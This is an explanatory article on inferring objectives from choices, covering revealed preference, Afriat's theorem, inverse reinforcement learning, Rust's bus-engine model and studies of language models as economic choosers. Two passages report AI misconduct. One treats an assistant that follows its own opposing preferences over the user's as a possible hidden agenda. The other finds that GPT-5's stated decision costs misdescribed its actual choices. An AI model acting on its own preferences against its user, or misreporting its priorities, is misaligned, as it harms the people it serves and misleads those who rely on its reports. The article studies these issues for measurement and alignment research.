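# Revealed preferences and learned objectives: specifying what people want from data

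## What does it mean to infer an objective from choices?

Inferring an objective from choices means working backwards from what someone did to what they were trying to get. Economists have done this since the 1930s, mainly to explain what consumers buy. They call the result a revealed preference, meaning a preference inferred from what a person chose when other options were available. Computer scientists call their version inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and they mostly use it to give a machine a goal that nobody has managed to write down. Developers of language models use a variant in which people compare answers and a scoring model learns from the comparisons.

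Suppose a driver pays a toll of 4 dollars to use a road that saves her ten minutes. An observer might conclude that she values her time at 24 dollars an hour or more. If she stays on the free road when the toll is 6 dollars, the observer can also infer an upper bound of 36 dollars an hour. Both bounds come from her choices, without anyone asking her what her time is worth. If someone had asked, her answer would have been a stated preference, which is a different kind of evidence with its own problems.

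The estimate depends on several assumptions. The observer assumed that the driver knew about the free road, was choosing for herself with her own money, and was right that the toll road would save her ten minutes. If her employer refunds tolls, the 4 dollars hardly affected her choice. If she wrongly believed that the toll road would save her twenty minutes, her payment shows only that she values her time at 12 dollars an hour or more, half the first estimate. The observer would see the same payment in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a general form of this problem. A complex choice, such as what to study, depends both on what a person believes will follow from each option and on how she evaluates those results, so the choice is evidence about the two together.

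Finally, the observer assumed that the roads differed only in time and money, but the toll road may also be better lit. The economist Kenneth Arrow required the description of an option to include "everything that matters to the agent", a phrase that *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* repeats, but observers seldom have such a complete description.

### Preference, utility and reward

A person has a preference when she ranks one option above another. A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. For many purposes only the order of the numbers matters, and economists then call the utility function ordinal. For example, scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as scores of 100, 7 and 0.

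A driver crossing a city makes a sequence of choices, each of which changes what she can do next. The standard model of such choices is the Markov decision process, which consists of states (where the driver is, the time, the traffic), actions (the turns open to her), transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from the present state to each possible next one), a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there. The reward function $r(s,a)$ scores taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step it lies in the future. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, whereas economists usually use "policy" to mean something like a tax or a regulation.

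Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that sets the economists' methods beside the computer scientists', define the value of following a policy from a starting state $s_0$ as the average discounted sum of the rewards it brings:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = E_\pi\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \beta\, r(s_1,a_1) + \beta^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big].$$

The subscripts count steps from the start, and $E_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. With $\beta = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 after one step, and about 3.5 after ten steps. The model's decision maker follows the policy with the highest value.

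A driver pays a 4 dollar toll because of what comes afterwards, even though paying has a negative reward at that moment. An observer who inferred rewards directly from actions would conclude that she enjoys paying. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the immediate reward $r$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, plus the discounted value of what follows. Choices are evidence about $Q$. To infer $r$ from $Q$, the observer has to work backwards through her planning, which requires knowing or assuming what she expected each road to lead to and how heavily she discounted it.

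### Choices with noise in them

A driver who always takes the best action will do the same thing every time she is in the same state. Real people don't, and a single stray choice is then enough to refute the model. The usual repair is the logit choice rule, also called softmax or Boltzmann choice, under which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}.$$

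The scale $\sigma$ sets how noisy the choices are. If two options differ in value by 1 and the scale is 1, the chance of choosing the better one is $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. A difference of 3 raises the chance to 95%, and with no difference it is 50%. For any two options that differ in value, the chance of choosing the better one approaches 100% as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero and 50% as $\sigma$ grows.

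Suppose ten minutes are worth 5 dollars to the driver, the toll is 4 dollars and the scale of the noise is 1 dollar. The toll road is then better by 1 dollar, and she takes it on 73% of her trips. An observer can work backward from that percentage. The logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, is about 1, so the values of the two roads differ by one unit of scale. If that unit is 1 dollar, her time is worth 30 dollars an hour. If it is 2 dollars, the difference is 2 dollars and her time is worth 36 dollars an hour. More trips at the same toll can't distinguish these two possibilities, but trips at a second toll can. At 5 dollars, she would take the toll road half the time if the scale is 1 dollar and 62% of the time if it is 2 dollars. So frequencies are evidence of how strongly someone prefers an option if the assumption about noise is right and prices vary enough.

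Researchers disagree about what the noise is. In the economic tradition of Daniel McFadden and John Rust, the driver never errs. She knows things that the observer doesn't, such as that she is late today, and if these hidden influences follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, the logit rule follows exactly. Two approaches from machine learning interpret the noise differently. Bayesian IRL treats it as error, so the driver sometimes picks the worse road, while another approach includes a bonus for randomness in the objective itself. For a single choice between two roads, all three give the same formula, so the distinction matters little for forecasting, but it does matter for designing a navigation app. If the driver had hidden reasons, the 27% of trips on the free road were right for her on those days, and the app shouldn't redirect her. If they were errors, the app could save her a dollar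 each time.

### Two origins

In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of demand on observed choice. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), he recalled that economists before 1938 would insist that people maximise their utility. When challenged to say what utility was, they replied that people would not have behaved as they did unless doing so maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson observed that this argument reduces to "people do what they do" once utility is cut out of it.

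Paul Samuelson wanted to know what the assumption of maximising ruled out. While arguing with one of his teachers, Gottfried Haberler, about the shape of consumers' preferences, he thought of a test that compares two shopping trips. Suppose a consumer buys basket A when basket B would have cost her less. Later, at different prices, she buys B when A would have cost less. No fixed ranking of the baskets fits both purchases, so they would refute the assumption that she is maximising one. Later work, including a theorem by Sydney Afriat, established when a whole set of purchases passes a test of this kind.

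Samuelson originally intended to get away from subjective mental states altogether, according to Hands's *The Road to Rationalization*, a history of consumer theory. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Samuelson may have changed his own mind. In *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, Hands (2014) finds that revealed preference theory is a broad programme with several sharply different versions, rather than the single theory others had seen.

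In the lecture, Samuelson treated an objective as a short way to describe behaviour, which can be useful even if nothing consciously pursues it. A physicist can describe a falling apple as minimising an integral without supposing that the apple deliberates. Similarly, a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs has ninety-nine demand functions, each depending on ninety-nine prices, and recording them all would take a huge amount of data. If the firm maximises profit, all of them can be derived from one function.

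IRL began because rewards can be hard to specify by hand. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its designer supplies. A reward for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Driving is much harder because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the designer would have to list every behaviour that matters and weight each one, including how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started instead from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well and looked for a reward under which that behaviour is optimal. They wanted to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that behave successfully. They called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which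 is close to Samuelson's reason for preferring one function to ninety-nine.

The two projects make different assumptions, though. Samuelson asked whether any objective fits the behaviour, and the answer could be no. Ng and Russell assumed the behaviour was optimal and asked which reward explained it, but too many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it "explains" any driver. Ng and Russell therefore added a heuristic, which was to pick a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

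### What an inferred objective is for

People infer objectives to predict behaviour, to imitate it, to act well in new circumstances, or to judge what is good for someone. Each purpose requires more to be true of the inferred objective than the one before, but the objective need not be more precise. For example, it takes very little precision to judge that an hour's delay is worse for a driver than a ten-minute one.

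Prediction is the least demanding use of an inferred objective. A traffic forecaster can use any reward, however odd, that correctly predicts how often drivers make each choice under conditions like those in the data. Brian Ziebart and colleagues fitted a reward to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in 2008, and Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a sample not used for fitting. Forecasters can also use what economists call "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour without inferring an objective. These can forecast the effect of a change if the historical record contains enough similar changes.

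A machine that imitates an expert has to act on what it infers. A forecaster who misjudges a rarely used junction gets one forecast wrong, but a car that misjudges it ends up on a road where it may have no demonstrations to follow, and has to carry on from there. The whole journey should turn out about as well as the expert's would have, by the expert's standards. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's as measured by the expert's own reward, although the algorithm may never recover that reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of the discounted totals of those features. A learner whose totals match the expert's earns the same value whatever the weights are, so it doesn't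 need to find them. This works only if the list of features includes what the expert cares about.

An inferred objective can help predict what a person will do in new circumstances, where there may be no past choices to match. Samuelson gave an example from physics. Someone who has memorised that light leaves a mirror at the angle at which it arrived can't use that rule to work out how a toe looks under bathwater, but the principle that light takes the quickest path covers both cases. An inferred objective is useful in this way only if it separates what the person wants from the surroundings in which she was pursuing it. Many objectives fit the data perfectly without doing this. Rawat and Rust give the example of a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of each action, which reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. Under this reward, the value a driver gets from crossing a bridge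 depends only on how often she has crossed it. If the road on the far side is closed, the model still predicts that she will drive onto the bridge as often as before.

Inferring people's preferences can help predict their choices under conditions that have not been observed. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that there was no record of what happens when it falls. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed how the market would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could raise total revenue from cars, cut carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off. Google Maps has also applied inferred preferences beyond the observed choices, on a far larger scale. Its engineers fitted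 a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16–24%.

The Danish results on revenue and emissions predict what people would do, so they hold if the model gets behaviour right in the new conditions. The claim that most citizens would be better off also assumes that satisfying the preferences behind people's car purchases is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this kind of assumption, since people also choose out of concern for others, views about justice and commitments to traditions. If preferences include all of these motives, they explain choices well but are a poor measure of welfare. Amartya Sen's criticism of revealed preference relies on such cases. The driver may pay the toll because the free road runs past a school and she would rather not add to the traffic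 there. An observer who thinks she paid 4 dollars to save ten minutes would then be wrong about her motive. An observer who knows about the school can predict her route on any road map, but could still be wrong to count the quieter street as a benefit to her.

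## When can choices be explained by any objective at all?

Before estimating what a shopper wants, an economist can check whether her purchases fit any objective at all. Paul Samuelson's test did this for two shopping trips, and a more general version does it for any number. Both require the prices she faced and what she bought.

Write $p_i$ for the prices on trip $i$ and $x_i$ for the bundle of goods she bought, so that she spent $p_i\cdot x_i$. Suppose another bundle, $x_j$, would have cost no more:

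$$p_i\cdot x_j \le p_i\cdot x_i.$$

If a shopper buys $x_i$ when she could have afforded $x_j$, economists call $x_i$ "directly revealed preferred" to $x_j$. If $x_j$ would have cost strictly less than $x_i$, the preference is strict, assuming there is always something she wants more of, because she could have bought $x_j$ and spent the difference on that. Without this assumption, no purchases could contradict the claim that she is maximizing an objective, since a shopper who is indifferent to everything can buy anything, just as a reward of zero everywhere explains any driver's behavior.

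### Contradictions between purchases

Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, if one bundle is directly revealed preferred to a different one, the second must not also be directly revealed preferred to the first. Suppose coffee costs $1 a bag and tea costs $2, and a shopper buys one bag of coffee and two of tea. A month later, coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1, and she buys two bags of coffee and one of tea.

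| Prices (coffee, tea) | Cost of 1 coffee, 2 tea | Cost of 2 coffee, 1 tea |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5, bought | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 5, bought |

On each trip, she could have bought the other bundle for a dollar less. Her purchases therefore violate the axiom, and no utility function that increases with more coffee and tea can explain both.

Comparing purchases two at a time can still miss contradictions. Suppose she has 2 dollars a day for fruit. On Monday she buys an apple for 2 dollars, when a banana costs 1 and a pear 3. On Tuesday she buys a banana for 2, when a pear costs 1 and an apple 3. On Wednesday she buys a pear for 2, when an apple costs 1 and a banana 3. Any two of these choices are consistent, but all three together imply that she prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles. It requires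 that if a chain of direct comparisons leads from $x_i$ down to $x_j$, then $x_i$ was not strictly cheaper than $x_j$ when she bought $x_j$. Unlike the weak axiom, GARP allows her to be indifferent, so she may buy different bundles of equal cost at the same prices.

### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that cycles are the only obstacle, and Hal Varian restated the result in terms of GARP in 1982. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents the theorem as a list of equivalent statements. The main ones are:

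1. Some utility function that rises with more of each good explains all the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$, one of each per trip, such that for every pair of trips $k$ and $s$

$$\phi_s \le \phi_k + \lambda_k\, p_k\cdot(x_s - x_k).$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the utility she got on trip $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is what an extra dollar was worth to her on that trip. The inequality means that bundle $s$ can be better than bundle $k$ by at most the value of the extra money $s$ would have cost. For the buyer of coffee and tea, the two inequalities are $\phi_2 \le \phi_1 - \lambda_1$ and $\phi_1 \le \phi_2 - \lambda_2$. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no such numbers exist.

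A maximiser satisfies GARP because utility stays level or falls at each step in a chain of comparisons. If the last bundle were then strictly preferred to the first, the first would need to have lower utility than itself, which is impossible.

For the other direction, suppose someone has found the numbers. They give a utility function directly:

$$U(x) = \min_k \{\phi_k + \lambda_k\, p_k\cdot(x - x_k)\}.$$

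Any bundle the shopper could have afforded on trip $k$ cost no more than $x_k$, so the $k$-th expression in the braces is at most $\phi_k$ for that bundle. $U$ is the smallest of the expressions, so it is at most $\phi_k$ too. At the bundle she bought, $U$ equals $\phi_k$, because the inequalities prevent the other expressions from being smaller. So nothing she could afford had a higher $U$ than what she bought. It takes more work to show that the numbers exist whenever GARP holds. Roughly, when there are no cycles, one can put the bundles in order and choose the numbers for one bundle after another.

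The function $U$ also has no jumps, rises with more of each good, and is concave, which rules out increasing returns. Afriat's theorem therefore implies that a shopper's true utility might have jumps or increasing returns, but no finite record of purchases from ordinary budgets could reveal them, because a function without them would explain the same record. The test takes little computation. For 25 purchases, a computer checks whether 625 linear inequalities in 50 unknowns have a solution.

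### What a consistent record predicts

Suppose the shopper had instead bought 3 bags of coffee and 1 of tea when coffee was cheap, and 1 of coffee and 3 of tea when tea was cheap. She again spent 5 dollars each time, but now the other bundle would have cost 7, so there is no contradiction. Setting both $\phi$s to 5 and both $\lambda$s to 1 gives a utility equal to the smaller of (coffee + 2 × tea) and (2 × coffee + tea). Raising $\phi_1$ to 6 works equally well, and under that utility she likes the first bundle better than the second. The purchases don't settle which of the two she prefers, let alone by how much. Krishnamurthy considers a single best estimate of the utility useless for this reason, and works with the whole set of functions that fit. (For sequences of decisions, the set of rewards that fit is a larger subject of its own.)

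The set still allows predictions. Suppose both goods now cost 1 dollar and she has 4 dollars to spend. If she bought 4 bags of coffee, she would be passing over 3 coffee and 1 tea, which costs the same. But on the first trip she paid 5 dollars for 3 coffee and 1 tea when 4 bags of coffee would have cost only 4, so the two purchases would contradict each other. The same argument excludes every bundle with less than one bag of either good. If her tastes haven't changed, she will buy between 1 and 3 bags of coffee. The two past purchases rule out half of her options without requiring us to assume a formula for her utility, but they don't show which of the remaining options she will choose.

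The chooser can also be a machine. Krishnamurthy applies the theorem to an adversary's radar, treating a drone's manoeuvres as prices and the radar's responses as purchases. The observer first tests whether the radar is optimising anything, then predicts how it will respond next.

### Nearly consistent choosers

GARP is an exact test, so a single contradiction fails a shopper's whole record. In 1972 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly a record fails. For a fraction $e$ between 0 and 1, $x_i$ counts as revealed preferred to $x_j$ only if $x_j$ would have cost at most $e$ times what the shopper spent on $x_i$. Lowering $e$ discards the comparisons where the alternative was only slightly cheaper. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest $e$ at which no contradictions remain.

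On both trips, the inconsistent buyer of coffee and tea passed over a bundle that cost 4/5 of what she spent. The contradiction persists at any $e$ above 0.8. At 0.8, each strict preference becomes a tie, which GARP permits, so her index is 0.8. She paid 5 dollars on the first trip when 4 would have bought a bundle that, judging by her second trip, she liked better. An index of 0.8 means that, by her own standards, she wasted up to 20% of her budget. A trader who could deal at both sets of prices could profit from her by buying each bundle where it costs 4 dollars and selling it to her where she pays 5. He would make 2 dollars for every 10 she spends.

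A high index is good evidence of consistency only if an inconsistent person would have scored lower. Suppose someone picks a point at random along each of the two coffee and tea budgets, spending all 5 dollars. The choices contradict each other only if each was also affordable under the other budget. A third of each budget line meets that condition, so the chance of a contradiction is one in nine, and the random chooser passes 89% of the time. If the budgets don't cross, as when prices stay the same and income rises, everyone passes. Households that get steadily richer can therefore look perfectly rational even if they choose at random.

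### Consistency in 1,182 Dutch adults

An experiment can avoid this weakness by choosing budgets that cross often. For *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a random budget line, and the participant divided points between a blue and a red account by choosing a spot on it. Only one account, picked at random with equal chances, would pay out. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid a quarter of a euro per point.

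The participants' average efficiency index was 0.881. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random from such budgets. The simulated people averaged 0.659, and all of them violated GARP. Among the real participants, 22.8% had no violations and 45.2% scored above 0.95, the threshold Varian had suggested for treating someone as a maximiser. Any such threshold is a convention, so the comparison with random choosers is better evidence. It rules out luck as an explanation for the typical score.

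Scores were higher on average among people with more income and education, among men and among the young. The largest gap was between young and old, at 5.1 percentage points. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, those where the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth on average. This difference barely changed when Choi and colleagues added controls for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan. They conclude that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that applies across many areas of life.

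This goes further than the data, which show a correlation in a fairly small sample (517 households in the main estimate). Later evidence also counts against a single general ability. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared people's supermarket purchases with their choices in experiments in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*. Consistency in the supermarket did not correlate with consistency in the risky experimental choices, although scores on different experimental tasks correlated moderately with one another.

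A perfect score doesn't mean that the choices were good, because GARP detects contradictions between choices and misses a mistake that someone makes every time. A participant who puts every point in the red account, whatever the line, is maximising "points in red" and scores 1, even though the two accounts are equally likely to pay. If the line allows 100 blue points or 50 red ones, she gets an even chance of 50 points when she could have had an even chance of 100. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added to each person's record its mirror image, with the colours swapped, and recomputed the index. Someone who cares only about money should treat the two colours alike, so adding the mirror image shouldn't lower her score. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

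### Language models as choosers

The same tests work on a language model, and they matter when someone delegates purchases or investments to it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose from a series of budgets and showed high but imperfect compliance with the axioms. It also cites work in which researchers extracted money from language models through sequences of bets and trades. Testing choices with Afriat's theorem doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so Andrews proposes using it in training to penalize a model whose answers to made-up choice problems contradict each other. This would make the model's choices consistent but not necessarily good, since a model that always puts all its money in the same account would incur no penalty.

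More capable AI models tend to choose more consistently. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to start the task it picked, so that the choice had a consequence. Cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, were rarer in more capable models.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their average return and their risk. A language model scores every possible next word and picks one by the logit rule, with a setting called temperature as the noise scale $\sigma$. For models with open internals, Buchanan and Foster could therefore read the scores that an economist studying people has to estimate. The models ranked investments almost without cycles and nearly always rejected an investment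 that had both a lower return and a higher risk. All twelve were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so the same instruction leads to different portfolios depending on which model carries it out.

The models did worse at ignoring details that shouldn't matter. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change its score. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model favoured one of those two over the other. The second effect violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the odds of choosing one option over another not depend on what other options are available. A model's ranking can stay the same despite such shifts, and Buchanan and Foster found that these shifts change its choices mainly when two options are nearly tied.

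### Fitting costs to a model's diagnoses

Passing a consistency test doesn't tell a hospital which mistakes a diagnostic model is trying hardest to avoid. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated this from decisions. In each case the model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. They assumed that it acts as if a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, a missed illness costs $c_{FN}$ and deferring costs $c_{defer}$. If the model puts the chance of illness at $p$, the expected costs are:

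- $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ for diagnosing the illness,
- $p\,c_{FN}$ for ruling it out,
- $c_{defer}$ for deferring.

Suppose the loss from a missed illness is four times the loss from a false alarm, and the loss from deferring is half the loss from a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability of illness, expected loss is lowest when the model rules the illness out below 12.5%, diagnoses it above 50% and defers in between. An observer can infer the loss ratios from where the decisions switch, but only if they know $p$. A model may defer often because it assigns a large loss to errors, or just because its probabilities often fall between the two thresholds. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked for the probability in a separate conversation, then estimated the losses with a logit choice rule.

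Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all models from 2025, on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The fitted costs, combined with the stated probabilities, implied the model's actual decision in 61–82% of cases. The costs that the models reported when asked directly did so far less often, only 24% of the time for GPT-5 at minimal effort. The comparison favours the fitted costs because they were chosen to match those same decisions, and for Llama they beat its best self-report by only one percentage point. Still, a hospital that relied on GPT-5's own description of its priorities would have been badly misled.

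Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, but often too little or too far, and sometimes the wrong way. When the prompt included GPT-5's own earlier probability estimate, its decisions at high effort matched its fitted costs in 100% of cases, up from 75%. But the fitted costs also changed, with a higher cost for deferral relative to mistakes. The method depends on separating beliefs from preferences, and here a prompt meant to change only the belief changed both. Fitted costs therefore describe a model under a particular prompt, and a hospital that rewrites the prompt should fit them again.

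### Whose preferences does an assistant follow?

When an assistant chooses on someone's behalf, its choices may mix her preferences with its own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to separate them, the Luce Alignment Model. It assumes that the assistant follows the person with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows its own preferences. Its chance of choosing option $x$ from a menu $S$ is

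$$P(x\mid S) = \alpha\,P_{\text{person}}(x\mid S) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{own}}(x\mid S).$$

Both probabilities on the right follow the logit rule in different notation, so an option's probability is its score divided by the total score of everything on the menu. The person's scores are $u$ and the assistant's are $v$. Suleymanov calls $\alpha$ compliance and calls the similarity of $u$ and $v$ alignment. An assistant with opposite preferences and full compliance books exactly what the person would have booked, and so does one that shares her preferences and ignores her. If compliance fell, only the assistant with opposite preferences would start to do harm.

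Suleymanov's worked example has three options, here three flights:

| | Person | Assistant's bookings | Assistant's own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C on offer | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Only A and B on offer | 3/5, 2/5 | 7/15, 8/15 | 1/3, 2/3 |

An analyst sees the first two columns and has to infer the third. The assistant seems indifferent among the flights if the analyst looks only at the full menu. But when C is removed, the odds of choosing A over B change from 1:1 to 7:8. A single logit rule would have kept those odds the same, so within this model the change means that the choices come from two different sets of preferences.

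We can calculate $\alpha$ from the size of the shift. The first step is to multiply the chance of A on the full menu by the chance of B on the short one, then subtract the same product with A and B exchanged. This gives 1/45 for the bookings and zero for any single logit rule. The second step is to repeat the calculation with the full-menu chances from the bookings and the short-menu chances from the person's choices, then the other way round, and add the two results. The sum is 2/45. In the model, the value for the bookings is always $\alpha$ times this sum, so $\alpha$ is 1/2. Subtracting the person's half from the bookings leaves the third column, in which the assistant ranks the flights in the opposite order to hers.

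If the analyst sees only the bookings, he can still recover both sets of preferences in almost all cases, provided there are at least four options. But he can't tell which set belongs to the person. If the assistant follows her preferences three quarters of the time, the bookings are the same as they would be if the two sets were exchanged and it followed hers a quarter of the time. He can therefore measure how much the two sets differ without knowing whose preferences the assistant mostly follows.

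This work is theoretical, with no data from real assistants, and one assumption looks doubtful. Suleymanov assumes that the assistant's own choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so any violation must come from mixing two sets of preferences. But Buchanan and Foster found such violations in language models that were choosing for nobody in particular, so an analyst could mistake ordinary sensitivity to the menu for a hidden agenda. An analyst who can also see the person's choices can test the model, because it requires every pair of options and every pair of menus that reveals $\alpha$ to give the same value. If the values differ, the analyst should reject the model before concluding that the assistant has a hidden agenda.

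## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward from behaviour?

In most IRL methods, the analyst guesses a reward, works out how someone with that reward would behave, compares this with what people did, and adjusts the guess until the two agree. A single choice involves no planning, so the arithmetic takes a few lines.

Suppose a toll road saves ten minutes. At a toll of 2 pounds, 80% of drivers pay, and at 3 pounds, 60% do. Let $w_t$ be the weight on a minute saved and $w_m$ the weight on a pound, measuring both in units of the noise scale $\sigma$. Under the logit rule, the logarithm of the odds of paying equals the difference in value between the two roads:

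$$10\,w_t - 2\,w_m = \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.386,$$
$$10\,w_t - 3\,w_m = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $w_m \approx 0.981$, and then $w_t \approx 0.335$. A minute is therefore worth $0.335/0.981$, or about 34 pence, which is about 20 pounds an hour.

The 2 pound toll alone would have given one equation with two unknowns. Noisy drivers who value their time at 29 pounds an hour ($w_m = 0.5$) would pay it as often as consistent drivers who value theirs at 16 pounds an hour ($w_m = 2$). A third toll would test the rule. The weights fitted to the first two tolls imply that 36% of drivers would pay a 4 pound toll, so if half of them did, the analyst would have to reject some part of the model.

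The tolls also have to vary for reasons unrelated to what drivers want. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of travel models, attaches this condition to any value of time derived from such weights. If the operator charged 3 pounds only at rush hour, when people are in more of a hurry, some of the 60% would have refused to pay that much at midday. The calculation would then understate how much midday drivers dislike paying and overvalue their time.

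### Harold Zurcher's buses

In a sequence of decisions, the log odds give differences in $Q$, so the analyst also has to model the planning. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the planning of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided, for every bus, whether to keep its engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Rust had about ten years of records and fitted his model to 8,156 monthly observations of 104 buses. Thirteen years before Ng and Russell's paper, he described inferring costs from decisions as the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which is to derive the best replacement rule from the costs.

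The state is $x$, the mileage since the last replacement. The rewards are

$$r(x,\text{keep}) = -c(x), \qquad r(x,\text{replace}) = -RC - c(0),$$

where $RC$ is the cost of replacing the engine and $c(x)$ is the monthly cost of running a bus at that mileage. Running costs include maintenance, fuel and insurance, and also the goodwill that Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down. Nobody keeps accounts of lost goodwill, so Rust inferred the total from Zurcher's decisions.

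If mileage were all that mattered, the best rule would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher replaced them at mileages from about 82,000 to 387,000. To explain this spread, Rust assumed that Zurcher saw things each month that the records left out, such as a failed component or a lack of free service bays. Under the usual assumption about their distribution, these hidden influences lead to the logit rule. Rust thought it inconsistent to add random error to a fixed-mileage rule instead, because the model would then assume both that Zurcher optimises and that he randomly departs from the optimum.

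Zurcher also knows that he will see such things in future months, and this affects his planning. The value of a state, before he sees that month's hidden influences, is

$$V(s) = \sigma \ln \sum_a \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Together these make up the soft Bellman equation, "soft" because the logarithm of the sum is a smoothed version of the maximum. If two actions are each worth 0 and the scale is 1, $V$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. It exceeds 0 because Zurcher can pick whichever action the hidden influences favour that month.

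$V$ appears on both sides of the equation, since this month's value depends on next month's. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm deals with this as follows:

1. Estimate from the odometer readings how fast mileage builds up. Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. In a typical month a bus had a 35% chance of staying in its interval, a 64% chance of moving up one and a 1% chance of moving up two.
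2. Pick trial values for $RC$ and for the rate at which $c(x)$ rises.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for those values. It has exactly one solution, and an analyst can reach it from any starting guess by computing $V$ from the equation over and over, because each round shrinks the error at least by the factor $\beta$. (Rust used a faster method.)
4. Compute the probability of each decision that Zurcher made, and multiply these together to get the likelihood of the whole record.
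5. Change the trial values in the direction that raises the likelihood, and go back to step 3.

On Rust's IBM PC, step 3 took about a minute and each evaluation of the likelihood took about four minutes. Solving a whole planning problem for every trial reward has been the field's main computational burden ever since.

With a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, Rust estimated the replacement cost $RC$ at 9.76 units of the noise scale. He estimated that monthly running costs rose by 0.0026 units for every 5,000 miles. Zurcher's choices don't determine how many dollars a unit is worth, but the average replacement in his cost data was 8,062 dollars. This makes a unit worth about 830 dollars, so monthly running costs rise by about 2 dollars for every 5,000 miles.

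Rust also fitted a version of the model in which Zurcher ignores the future. He would then replace an engine only when the saving in that one month covered the whole price, so to explain his replacements, monthly running costs have to rise steeply, by about 78 dollars for every 5,000 miles. The cost slopes estimated from the same decisions therefore differ by a factor of more than thirty, depending on how far ahead the analyst assumes Zurcher looked.

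The full sample favours the forward-looking version, with a p-value of 0.0004. The evidence is weaker within each group of buses, with p-values of 0.03 for the newer ones and 0.05 for the older ones. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found a small error in how the original program coded mileage after a replacement, but correcting it barely changed these p-values. The shape of the cost curve is less certain. Rust tried several shapes, his test rejected none of them, and he chose between them partly on what he already knew about buses.

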